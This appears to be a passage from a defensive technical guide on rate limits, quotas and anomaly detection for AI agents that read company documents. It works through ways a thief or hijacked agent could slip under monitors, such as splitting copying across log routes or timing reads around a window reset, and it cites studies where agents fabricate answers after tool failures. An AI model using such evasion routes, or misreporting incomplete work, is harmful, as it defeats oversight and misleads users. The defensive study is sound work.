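A plain count gives a merger agreement and a canteen menu equal weight. Weighting corrects this by making sensitive documents use up more of the limit. Parkinson and colleagues trace this idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON proposed that intelligence staff spend tokens to access documents. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document, on screen only, for one day. Riskier access would take more tokens, and staff who ran out would have to ask a manager.

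If the invented company gave its most important contracts a weight of 50, the agent's 500 points would cover 500 ordinary documents or ten of those contracts, so a thief who went straight for the contracts would still get ten. A weight of 250 would cut that to two, but then a lawyer who needed three in one day couldn't have them. Weights are therefore useful for documents of moderate importance, but can't protect a document whose loss would be unacceptable on its own. Parkinson and colleagues recommend an outright ban, or approval for each use, wherever nobody could undo the misuse. *Bounded Agents* (2026) includes a separate ceiling on the class of sensitive data that a session may touch. This ceiling can only fall as work passes to sub-agents.

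Weights also depend on labels, so a support case containing a password weighs the same as any other support case unless someone has noticed the password. If agents can look up each document's weight, a hijacked agent can use the weights to find the valuable files. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that grouping weights into broad bands may reduce this risk.

### Where to keep the count

An instruction in the prompt to read no more than 500 documents doesn't enforce a limit. The model may lose count, injected text may tell it to continue, and someone who steals the credential can retrieve documents without running the prompt. As Silverlock puts it, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." The count has to be kept somewhere the model can't change it, and there are four main options.

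| Place | Information available there | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | Task, person served, exact request | Use of a stolen credential elsewhere; scripts that send their own requests |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Agent, request and response, for every tool behind it | Any credential that works directly at the document store |
| Document store | Every file or extract it delivers | Copies in caches, backups and other systems |
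| Network exit | Destination and volume of traffic | Thefts from outside the network; approved destinations |

The agent's own software has the best information about why a request is happening, but it can miss many of the documents the agent reads. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the model writes a script and the software runs it as one step, a check on each step won't detect what the script does. The script might fetch 1,000 documents. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents, avoids a similar error by counting agents' requests at a proxy instead of relying on the agent software's count of its iterations. The agent's software also can't count requests made without it, and the thief who stole Drift's access tokens didn't need to run the chat agent's software.

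A gateway can apply one set of counters to every agent and tool. OpenPort makes the gateway the only point that agents can reach from outside and requires it to check limits before it runs any tool. This protects the documents only if an agent's access token doesn't also work at the document store. The Model Context Protocol has rules that help. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) forbids "token passthrough", in which a server accepts an access token without checking that the token was meant for it, then forwards the token to the service behind it. One reason is that passthrough can bypass rate limits and monitoring. The protocol's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers to accept only access tokens meant specifically for them.

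The gateway then needs its own credential to fetch documents, and that credential becomes the main target for theft. The company should restrict its use to the gateway's network address. Parkinson and colleagues add that credentials left inside individual tools can give an agent more access than the central system has on record.

A counter at the document store covers all these routes, since every read of the original goes through the store. But a request may not identify the run or person it was for, particularly if the gateway uses one credential for all agents. With a cloud service such as SharePoint, the provider also sets the built-in limits, so a customer may only be able to count reads afterwards from the logs.

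A counter at the network exit can catch traffic that bypasses the agent's software, including traffic from scripts. Silverlock notes that the network can usually identify the destination, but often not what an encrypted connection carries. Such a counter would have missed the Drift theft because the records went from Salesforce to the thief without crossing the victims' networks.

For the invented company, the gateway is the best place for the main count, with the document store's log as a check. If that log contains an agent's read that the gateway did not record, someone has probably bypassed the gateway.

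### Missing, merged and late log records

Microsoft 365 logs file copying under several names, and the software company Splunk has three separate detection rules for it. *O365 Exfiltration via File Download* counts downloads, *O365 Exfiltration via File Access* counts files that a script may have fetched without triggering a download event, and *O365 Exfiltration via File Sync Download* counts files copied through synchronisation. If each rule had a threshold of 200, a thief could take 190 files by each route, 570 in total, without setting off an alert. A single counter should cover all three routes, because groups such as BlackFile don't always trigger download events.

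When Copilot reads a file for a user, the log records the read under another event name, "CopilotInteraction" instead of the usual "FileAccessed", according to *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* by Pistachio, a security training company. Pistachio also found that a user could keep a file out of the log by asking Copilot to summarise it without giving a link. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says that the event was logged but lacked the file's name. A counter of distinct documents can't use such an event. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 but told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers.

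Logs of how people use non-Microsoft AI applications may be missing because Microsoft charges for them separately from its enterprise subscription.

Email logs can stop recording individual reads when reading is heaviest. Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* says that if a mailbox generates more than 1,000 access records in under 24 hours, Microsoft stops recording individual reads there for the next 24 hours. A counter based on those records would then show no activity, even if a thief were reading the rest of the mailbox. However, the log marks the mailbox as throttled, and Elastic's *Excessive Microsoft 365 Mailbox Items Accessed*, another detection rule, treats that mark alone as a warning. A circuit breaker could trip on the same mark with few false trips, since Microsoft puts the share of mailboxes affected below 1%.

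Even when the logging works, one email record can stand for many messages. Microsoft merges reads within two minutes of each other into one record, with the number of reads in a separate field. When desktop Outlook synchronises a mailbox, the log records only the folder, and Microsoft advises investigators to assume that an attacker who synchronised a folder took everything in it. A counter has to use this information rather than the number of records.

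Late records can make the counter miss a theft or report one that didn't happen. If the log reaches the counter 15 minutes late, a thief reading 600 documents a minute has 9,000 before the first one is counted. A rate limit of 20 a minute would reduce that to 300, but only if the gateway applies it to each request as it arrives. After an outage, two hours of ordinary records may arrive within a minute and look like a theft. The counter should use the time of each read, not the time its record arrived, and ignore duplicate records. If records stop arriving, the counter should show the agent's total as unknown, not zero. The company should decide in advance how long an agent may keep reading while its total is unknown.

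## Setting the rate and volume limits

To keep SharePoint fast and reliable, Microsoft limits how quickly an application can read from it. Those limits are far too generous to stop a theft, so a company needs to set its own.

### How much SharePoint lets an application copy

Microsoft's *Avoid getting throttled or blocked in SharePoint Online* measures requests in resource units. Downloading a file uses one unit, a query that returns several items usually uses two, and any operation on permissions uses five. Movebot's *SharePoint API Limits*, written for users of a data migration tool, also lists a download as one unit. Microsoft allows each application 3,750 units a minute and 3.6 million a day in an organisation with 5,001 to 15,000 licences, such as the invented company with its 6,000. It also caps each application's downloads at 400 GB an hour.

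If each download uses one unit, a thief with one application's credential could copy 3,750 documents a minute, or 225,000 an hour. That is 225 GB an hour, well within the download cap, and the thief would have all 2 million of the company's documents in just under nine hours. Microsoft suggests planning on an average of two units per request. At two units per download, the thief would use up the day's 3.6 million units in 16 hours, after copying 1.8 million documents. The thief could copy the other 200,000 only with the next day's units, so the whole theft would take just under 26 hours.

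If the thief took over an agent with delegated authority, the user's limit of 3,000 requests every five minutes, or ten a second, would apply. If the user could open every document in the store, copying it would again take 56 hours. A thief who controlled three unrelated applications could use the organisation's whole allowance of 56,250 units every five minutes and copy the store in about three hours.

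In practice, SharePoint may slow a thief down sooner. In *Unexpected 429 Errors from SharePoint /list and /content APIs*, a developer, Santosh_Hegde (2025), reported that SharePoint began refusing requests after about 1,000 files, at only 150 calls a minute. Copying the whole store at that pace would take nine days. But a company can't rely on these refusals because it can't predict them, and Microsoft may change even the published limits at any time.

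Customers can also pay to raise the limits. When Microsoft has spare capacity, it offers to multiply an application's allowance by two to ten, and it charges $0.02 per 1,000 standard requests. If downloads count as standard requests, copying the entire store would add $40 to the company's bill. For bulk extraction, Microsoft recommends a separate service, Microsoft Graph Data Connect, which has no throttling limits. A company that uses either service should tightly restrict who can switch it on.

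### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

A fixed window is the simplest way to enforce a limit. The gateway counts the documents an agent reads, refuses further reads once the count reaches the limit, and resets the count at a set time, such as midnight. With a limit of 400 a day, a thief who starts at 23:55 can read 400 documents before midnight and another 400 just after, taking 800 within ten minutes without exceeding either day's limit. Any fixed window allows up to twice its limit in a short period around the reset.

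A sliding window closes this gap because it always ends at the present moment. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that applies one to agents' requests to AI models. The proxy records the time of each request and counts those from the past minute. Once the count reaches the limit, new requests wait until the oldest counted request drops out of the window. To count distinct documents over 24 hours, a gateway would store each document's identifier with the time of its latest read.

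A sliding window still allows all 400 reads in the first minute. A token bucket prevents this by limiting the burst separately. The bucket holds up to B tokens, which are permits to read and are unrelated to access tokens. Each document delivered uses one token, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket is full.

```
at the start:
    tokens = B
    last = now

for each request that would deliver n documents:
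    tokens = min(B, tokens + r × (now − last))
    last = now
    if n ≤ tokens:
        tokens = tokens − n
        deliver the documents
    else:
        refuse, and give the wait: (n − tokens) / r
```

A request for more than B documents can never succeed, however long the caller waits, so the caller has to split it.

The bucket limits how many documents anyone can read in a period of length T. It holds at most B tokens when the period starts, and at most rT more arrive before it ends. Since each document uses one token, nobody can read more than B + rT documents, no matter how many requests they send. To read that many, a thief would have to start with a full bucket and use every token before the period ends.

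Microsoft's identity service already uses a token bucket. Most requests take one unit from the bucket, listing an organisation's users takes two, and listing a group's members takes three. A document gateway can use a token bucket to limit short bursts and sliding windows to limit requests over longer periods.

### Limits for the contract-review agent

The contract-review agent's limits in the earlier examples, 20 documents a minute and 500 a day, were round numbers. Limits that fit its work more closely can be much tighter. Suppose each of its reads has to pass three limits: a bucket of 60 tokens that refills at 30 an hour, a quota of 400 distinct documents in any 24 hours, and a quota of 4,000 in any 30 days.

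A typical run reads about 30 documents, so two runs can start together without waiting. The daily quota is 50 documents above the agent's busiest day. At 150 documents a day, the agent would read 3,150 in 21 working days, and the 30-day quota is higher to allow for some busy days.

| Period | Bucket alone | Daily quota alone | 30-day quota alone | Most anyone can read | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
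| One hour | 90 | 400 | 4,000 | 90 | 0.0045% |
| 24 hours | 780 | 400 | 4,000 | 400 | 0.02% |
| 30 days | 21,660 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The bucket is the tightest limit for the first 11 hours and 20 minutes, until 60 + 30T reaches 400. After that, the daily quota is the tightest. A thief who stops just short of it every day to avoid tripping the circuit breaker reaches the 30-day quota on the eleventh day. A thief who stayed under all three limits for a year could take almost 50,000 documents, or about 2.5% of the store, if the agent itself read nothing. If the agent is still working, it uses most of the allowance, and the thief can take only about 850 documents in 30 days before the breaker trips.

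The bucket helps most against fast thefts. Under the old limits, the thief who requested 600 documents a minute at two in the morning had taken 500 by 2:25. With the bucket, the thief would get 60 in the first six seconds and then one every two minutes, for a total of 72 by 2:25. SharePoint's own limits would allow 225,000 documents in an hour, 2,500 times as many as the bucket.

The right split between burst and refill depends on how quickly the company can contain a theft. A thief could read 65 documents in ten minutes, nearly all from the initial burst, or 300 over an eight-hour night, mostly from the refill. If the agent works only in office hours, the company can stop the refill overnight and limit the thief to 60 documents.

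These limits will slow some legitimate work. The agent can read at most 300 documents in eight hours, so the 350 it read on its busiest day would have taken at least nine hours and 40 minutes. A refill of 40 documents an hour would have let it finish within eight hours, but would also let a thief take ten more documents an hour.

Repeat reads should also use tokens from the bucket, even though the two quotas count distinct documents. Otherwise, a thief could copy everything the agent had already read that day without using any tokens.

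### Deriving the numbers

If an agent has a history, the company can start with a few months of its logs. It removes known incidents and errors, finds the most documents the agent read in any one hour, any 24 hours and any 30 days, and adds a margin to each. It then replays the log against the proposed limits to see which legitimate reads they would have refused.

The measurement has to use the same kind of window as the limit. Suppose the agent read 350 documents on Monday afternoon and 100 on Tuesday morning. The highest count for a calendar day would be 350, but the count over a sliding 24-hour window would reach 450 and exceed the quota.

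The margin above normal use matters more when a company runs many agents. If each of 400 agents had a quota high enough for 99% of its working days, the company could expect about four false trips every working day.

A company should also test its limits on data it did not use to set them. For example, it could set limits from one quarter's logs and check them against the next quarter's. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which describes a defence against attacks that make agents waste resources, chose its overall budget on validation data and froze it before the final test. The defence also caps each task run at 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, though 400 calls to Microsoft's Copilot Retrieval API could return 10,000 extracts.

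Some limits can come from the user's request. *RATION* (2026), an access control system for agents, uses a language model to extract them, such as the most calls a tool may make or the largest value it may accept. The instructions forbid the model to invent restrictions or to turn a minimum into a maximum. If a lawyer asks for a review of "the 12 agreements with this supplier", that run's limit could start at 12, with some extra for amendments. Many requests contain no number, so the usual limit of 100 would still apply. The number must come only from the lawyer's request. If it could come from a document the agent reads, an attacker could raise the limit by hiding a line in a contract.

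#### Scheduled peaks

In the earlier takeover example, the agent had 900 extra agreements to read by Friday. Raising its daily quota to 1,300 for the week would give a thief the same increase. It also wouldn't be enough, because 900 agreements on top of a normal month's 3,150 would exceed the 30-day quota.

A separate allowance is safer. The company can list the 900 agreements, or the folder that holds them, and give the agent a second bucket and quota that work only for those documents and expire on Friday. The ordinary limits still apply to everything else. This works for any peak the company can foresee, such as a quarter-end review. Emergencies need a different method, because nobody can list the documents in advance.

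#### New agents

A new agent has no logs, so its first limits have to come from its owner's estimate of documents per task and tasks per day. Trial runs on test documents can check that estimate. A generous limit during the trial may not increase the agent's retrievals much. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. Newer models may respond differently to a larger budget.

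In production, the agent can start with a low quota, such as 100 a day, and someone can approve small increases. After a month, the company can set the limits from its logs. It should run another trial when it changes the model, since a stronger model may read more to do the same job, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in PromptArmor's demonstration.

### Bulk queries and parallel requests

The gateway can't deduct the right amount from the bucket without the number of documents a request will deliver. For a search or an export, that number may be unknown until the query runs. In the Drift case, the thief sent a single query for up to 10,000 support cases.

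The gateway can enforce the limit by delivering results in pages of at most 25 documents. It takes 25 tokens before it requests each page and returns any it didn't need. An export of 10,000 documents would then stop after two pages, with 50 documents delivered and ten tokens left. The gateway could instead ask the data source for a count first and refuse the query if the count exceeds the tokens available, but this is less dependable because a count can be slow on a large store and the number may change before the query runs. Some export jobs run as a single operation that the gateway can't divide. An agent without a separate allowance for such jobs shouldn't have permission to start them.

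Parallel requests can together take more from the bucket than it holds, just as they can exceed the limit on a daily counter. The system therefore has to check the bucket and subtract from it in one indivisible step, usually with a lock that lets only one request through at a time.

An adjustable cap on simultaneous requests is easy to get wrong. Agyemang and colleagues first used a standard Python component and changed its internal value to adjust the cap. Under heavy load, it stopped working without reporting an error, so they replaced it with an explicit counter protected by a lock.

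If a company runs five copies of its gateway and each keeps its own bucket for the agent, a thief who spreads requests across them can take 300 documents at once instead of 60. Giving each copy a bucket of 12 restores the limit of 60, but then no copy can deliver a page of 25 documents. A counter shared by all the copies solves both problems. It adds a short delay to every read, which hardly matters for an agent that reads 150 documents a day.

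### Retries after a refusal

A data source that receives too many requests normally returns status code 429. The response often includes a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait. Microsoft counts refused requests towards its limits, so software that ignores the header and retries immediately can keep itself locked out. If many agents do this at once, their retries can overload the service.

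A company shouldn't count refusals as reads in its own document quotas, because an agent that keeps repeating refused requests could use up its daily quota without receiving any documents. It is better to count refusals separately and alert someone when an agent receives hundreds in a minute.

Agents can fail even when only a few share a service. In April 2026 Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 coding agents through one shared key to an AI service, and three failed with connection errors. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart. In a later test against a simulated service, ten uncoordinated agents all failed, but only one in ten failed when HIVEMIND managed their requests. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so more persistent agents might have done better without HIVEMIND. Automatic retries helped most,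 while 81.8% of agents still failed in an 11-agent test that relied on capping simultaneous requests alone.

HIVEMIND roughly doubles the wait before each retry and adds a random amount, known as jitter, so successive waits might be 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5 seconds. Jitter keeps agents that failed together from all retrying at the same moment. If a response includes a Retry-After header, its value replaces the calculated wait, so agents that receive the same value could all retry at once. Adding a few random seconds to that value avoids this.

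Short automatic retries don't suit the contract-review agent's bucket. Once it is empty, the next token takes two minutes to arrive, and enough tokens for a page of 25 documents take 50 minutes. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, recommends waiting and retrying only if the wait is a minute or less. For longer waits, the software should switch to another model or stop, and tell the user when to try again. If a daily or weekly allowance has run out, the software should never retry with the same account. It should try the next account, then a backup, before giving up. That advice concerns subscriptions to AI models, where a second account provides extra capacity. For company documents, switching accounts would bypass the quota, so developers should disable it.

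The wording of a refusal also affects whether agents retry. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, gave five OpenAI models tasks in which a tool call hit a rate limit. The models completed 6% of the tasks when the message was "Wait before retrying.", which GitHub uses, and 88% when the message named the call to repeat. The models had no clock and the repeated call worked immediately, so the experiment measured only whether they tried again. Xu and Wu also surveyed 150 widely used Model Context Protocol servers and found 20 rate-limit messages that told the caller to wait and retry, none of which named the call.

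Detailed guidance can make an agent more likely to give up when a rate limit blocks it. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on tasks in GitLab, a platform for software projects, and blocked some of their write requests for one or five seconds. With GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, a single automatic retry raised the number of full successes from 21 to 46 out of 48. In a separate comparison, guidance that listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked did worse than a neutral reminder to continue. In 20 cases, the guided agent gave up and blamed the rate limit, while its counterpart with the neutral reminder succeeded.

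These results suggest leaving short waits to ordinary software and involving the model only when it has a decision to make.

| Situation | What the agent's software does | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of a minute or less | Waits and repeats the call | Nothing |
| Longer wait for the bucket | Pauses a background run, or tells a waiting user | No documents returned; repeat this named call after the stated time |
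| Daily or 30-day quota reached | Stops, without trying another credential | No documents returned; don't retry; list what remains unread |

Each refusal also needs a fixed code that software can recognise. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues require consistent 429 replies and machine-readable reason codes in OpenPort.

### Incomplete answers

When the bucket has eight tokens left and the agent asks for 25 documents, the gateway could deliver eight and leave out the rest. The agent might then give a lawyer bad advice, such as that none of the supplier's contracts contains an exclusivity clause, when it has read only a third of them.

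Experiments with other kinds of tool failure suggest that an open refusal is safer than silently returning partial results. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents tasks and made their tools fail in nine ways. When a tool returned only part of the data as if nothing were wrong, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied permission to read a file, they did so in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750. The experiments did not test rate limits, but a shortened list of contracts would mislead an agent similarly.

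*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports a similar gap. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but treated a plausible wrong value as one in only 58.8%.

A partial result can still be useful, but it has to be labeled as partial. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. A search for documents from 1920 returned the line "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched and the tool could fetch only 20. In tests of such searches, 62% of agents' answers made unsupported claims about the total. None did after Jeffries changed the wording to give the cap and the full number and to warn that the list was incomplete. With the original wording, other models asked to check the answers accepted a false answer every time, because they saw the same misleading line.

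The total number of matching documents could also help a thief find where the most relevant material is stored. The gateway could report only that more documents match, though Jeffries tested wording that included the total.

Stating a result limit in the tool's documentation is not enough to ensure that agents account for it. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), agents were told that their search tool returned at most five results, but when it returned five calendar events, they treated these as the complete list. A stronger model may not fix the problem because, as *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out, it cannot supply a fact that the tool leaves out.

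An empty list is a poor way to refuse a search, since it looks the same as a search with no matches. In *SilentProbe* (2026), most answers after empty results were suitably cautious, but one model repeatedly claimed that 5 to 7 million engineers worked at US companies, a figure no tool had returned. Refusals can also be missed in batches. Microsoft Graph lets software combine several requests into a batch and reports the batch as successful even if some requests were throttled, so the agent's software has to check each one.

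The agent's standing instructions can also help. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted values they didn't have, or invented reasons for withholding them, in 10–25% of cases after a tool failed. Adding one sentence that gave the agent a way to report the failure cut this rate roughly tenfold. For the contract-review agent, the sentence could require every report to list the contracts it couldn't read. The company could then check that list against the gateway's log.

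Ideally, the agent would plan its reading so that it rarely reached a limit, but agents can't yet be relied on to do this unaided. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict how much more of their budget they would need and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between general ability and budget awareness. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* reports that telling agents how much budget they have left improves their results.

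That conflicts with security, because the thief who copied Cloudflare's support cases looked up Salesforce's limits first. The company can reduce the risk by telling the agent only how many of the current run's 100 documents remain. The software that starts the run can supply this number, so someone who has stolen only the credential can't look it up at the data source. The agent can then choose the 100 contracts that matter most, without learning its daily quota or how much of it other runs have used.

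## Setting anomaly thresholds

Anomaly thresholds are meant to catch reading that the fixed limits allow but that is unusual for the agent. For example, the contract-review agent may read up to 400 documents in any 24 hours but normally reads about 150. A thief could copy 60 documents a day on top of the agent's own work, or 90 at three in the morning, when the agent has never worked, without reaching that quota.

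### Building the baseline

The company first has to choose what to measure. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections, because different types of agent behave very differently. It suggests, for example, counting a support agent's retrievals across customers and a data-analysis agent's queries.

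For the contract-review agent, useful measures include documents per hour, documents per task run, the share of documents it has never opened before, searches that only list or count files, and the network addresses it connects from. Documents per run helps distinguish a heavier workload from odd behaviour. If the lawyers start ten runs a day instead of five, the daily total doubles, but each run still reads about 30 documents. A gateway can collect most of these measures. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for agents, uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, so it doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

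The right threshold also depends on the time of day. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a 200-person company with 415,040 log events a day and added attacks. Every detection method that kept false alarms low missed the bulk thefts that showed up in only one log. Canale then added a baseline for each account, table and hour of the day, which found 29 of 39 such thefts without extra false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 surges in copying between sites. Canale wrote the new baseline after seeing which attacks had escaped, so it might do worse on other attacks.

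Dividing the data by hour and weekday also leaves few observations in each group. Four weeks of logs contain only four Mondays, so it is usually better to compare ten o'clock on Monday with ten o'clock on all working days.

Comparing an agent with similar agents can explain some unusual reading. Since 2018, Google has used a system called Facade to find suspicious access by its staff to documents, database tables and internal websites. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Facade* that the system scores how unlikely a person is to open a file, based on their role, team and meetings, and on who has opened the file before. It also discards an alarm when several people with similar colleagues open similar files at about the same time, since they probably share a project. Similarly, if three legal agents all start reading about the same takeover, they are probably working on it.

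That filter assumes a thief can't easily compromise several accounts at once. The assumption is weaker for agents that share a blueprint's credentials, so the company should let agents vouch for each other only if their credentials are separate.

A new agent can use the thresholds of agents that do similar work until it has about a month of its own logs. If no similar agent exists, its low starting quota and the tripwires have to suffice until then.

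### Why three standard deviations mislead

Suppose the contract-review agent read these numbers of documents on 20 working days, sorted from lowest to highest:

```
 88  102  107  108  115  120  127  129  135  140
140  146  150  153  160  160  178  187  217  338
```

The agent read a mean of 150 documents a day and a median of 140. All the reading was legitimate, including the 338 documents on the busiest day. The daily totals are skewed because they can't fall below zero, while a single contract with a long chain of amendments can double the total for a day.

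A common rule sets the threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations. If an agent's hourly counts followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, they would exceed this threshold about once in 740 checks. If they instead followed an exponential distribution, with many quiet hours and a few very busy ones, they would exceed it about once in 55. With 400 agents checked every hour, the normal distribution would produce about 13 false alarms a day and the exponential about 176.

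One unusual day can also distort the rule. The standard deviation of the series is 54, so the threshold is 312 documents a day. Without the busiest day, it would be 236. If that day had been an undetected theft, including it would have let the thief take 76 more documents a day without exceeding the threshold.

### Percentiles and the median

A high percentile makes no assumption about the shape of the data. The 95th percentile of the series is 217, the 19th of the 20 values, and the agent exceeded it on one of the 20 days. But percentiles can't describe events rarer than the log contains. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) points out that N observations don't support a false alarm rate below 1/N. The invented company needs a rate of 1 in 67,000 hourly checks, which would require nearly eight years of one agent's logs.

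A robust deviation replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median distance of the counts from their median, which is 20 documents here.

```
threshold = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD
          = 140 + 3 × 1.4826 × 20
          = 229
```

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normal. Removing the busiest day leaves this threshold at exactly 229. But the rule treats high and low counts alike, so it raises too many alarms on skewed data. Applying it to the logarithms of the counts, which shortens the upper tail, gives a threshold of 265.

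An agent that is idle most of the time has a median and a MAD of zero, so a single read would count as an anomaly. The company can avoid this by also requiring a minimum count, such as 30 documents. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) similarly flags a change in an AI model only when the test statistic is at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and also above a fixed value.

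### Moving averages and the cumulative sum

These thresholds judge each day separately, so they can miss a small theft that continues for weeks. A moving average takes recent days into account. In one common form, each new count x updates the average m:

```
m = 0.8 × m + 0.2 × x
```

The company could raise an alarm when a count exceeds the average by, say, 60%. This suits an agent whose workload grows, because the threshold rises with the average, but retrievals made during a theft also raise the threshold.

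The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses over a fixed reference:

```
S = max(0, S + x − 175)
raise an alarm if S > 100
```

The reference of 175 is the mean of 150 plus an allowance of 25. The allowance is usually half the shift the company wants to detect, and the shift here is 50 documents a day. Ordinary days bring the sum back to zero. The company can enter any count above 229 as 229 so that one busy day doesn't cause an alarm, since the other rules deal with single peaks. In the 20-day series, the sum then stays at or below 54 unless the busiest days come close together.

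Now suppose a thief starts copying 60 documents a day.

| Day | Agent's own reading | With the thief's | Moving average | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 200 | 160 | 25 |
| 2 | 150 | 210 | 170 | 60 |
| 3 | 120 | 180 | 172 | 65 |
| 4 | 155 | 215 | 181 | 105 |

None of these totals exceeds the quota or any single-day threshold. The moving average has risen from 150 to 181 in four days, so the theft already looks more normal than when it began. The cumulative sum raises an alarm on the fourth day, after the thief has taken 240 documents. Without that alarm, the thief could have taken about 850 before the agent reached its 30-day quota.

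The limit of 100 should come from data. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) records the highest sum in each of many healthy runs, then chooses a limit that only an acceptable share of those runs would exceed. The company could set its limit the same way, using the highest sum from each normal month.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate how often an agent would legitimately read more than it ever has before. The usual method, called peaks over threshold, looks only at counts above a high starting value u. It fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which those counts exceed u, then extends the curve to rarer events:

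```
threshold = u + (σ/γ) × ((q × n/N)^(−γ) − 1)
if γ = 0:   u + σ × ln(N / (q × n))
```

n is the number of counts, N is the number of counts above u, and q is the acceptable chance of a false alarm per check. The fit gives σ, the typical size of an excess, and γ, the heaviness of the tail.

In the series, seven counts exceed 150, by an average of 49 documents. If γ is zero, σ equals that average. For a false alarm on one day in 100, the threshold is 150 + 49 × ln(35), or 324. For one day in 1,000, it is 437, which is above the daily quota, so the alarm would never trigger.

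Seven peaks are far too few for a reliable fit. If γ were 0.3 with the same average excess, the threshold for one day in 1,000 would rise from 437 to about 700. A higher starting value reduces bias by keeping ordinary counts out of the fit, but it leaves fewer peaks. *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) follows a recommendation to start at the 98th percentile and choose q between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. A year of hourly counts would provide about 175 peaks above that percentile.

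*Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) adapts the method to data that arrive continuously. The user mainly has to choose the acceptable risk. The paper also presents a version for data that drift. This version first subtracts the average of recent normal values, as *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) explains, so gradual changes can mislead it as easily as they mislead a moving average.

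The method can in principle reach rates below 1/N, but *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* tested only rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A company that extrapolates to 1 in 67,000 should therefore check the result against its own logs. A company with less than about a year of hourly data would do better to start with the robust threshold for sudden jumps and the cumulative sum for lasting ones.

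### Most alarms are false

Thefts are rare and checks are frequent, so even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a rule flagged all 20 of those records and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

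The invented company checks 400 agents every hour, which makes 9,600 checks a day. Suppose it suffers two thefts a year and detects 90% of them, or 1.8 on average. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, it also gets 9.6 false alarms a day, or about 3,500 a year.

```
share of alarms that are real = 1.8 / (1.8 + 3,504) = about 1 in 1,950
```

The same calculation gives the results for stricter rates, if detection stays at 90%.

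| False alarm rate per check | False alarms | Real alarms among all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6 a day | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1 in 9,600 | 1 a day | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 67,200 | 1 a week | 1 in 30 |
| 1 in 1.95 million | 1.8 a year | 1 in 2 |

Catching more thefts would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the company caught every theft at the 0.1% rate, only about one alarm in 1,750 would be real. In practice, a stricter threshold misses more thefts, so the lower rows of the table are somewhat optimistic.

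Staff eventually stop taking alarms seriously if too many are false. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the problem Axelsson described remains and that researchers still don't clearly understand how low a false alarm rate has to be.

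Very low false alarm rates are possible, at least when monitoring people. Facade's designers aimed for ten investigations a day in a company with over 100,000 employees. Against simulated attacks, Kantchelian and colleagues report a false positive rate as low as 0.0003% for single events, which would mean one false alarm every five weeks at the invented company. But Facade doesn't depend on counting documents, which its designers rejected as the main signal because it reveals only large thefts, and only after they have happened.

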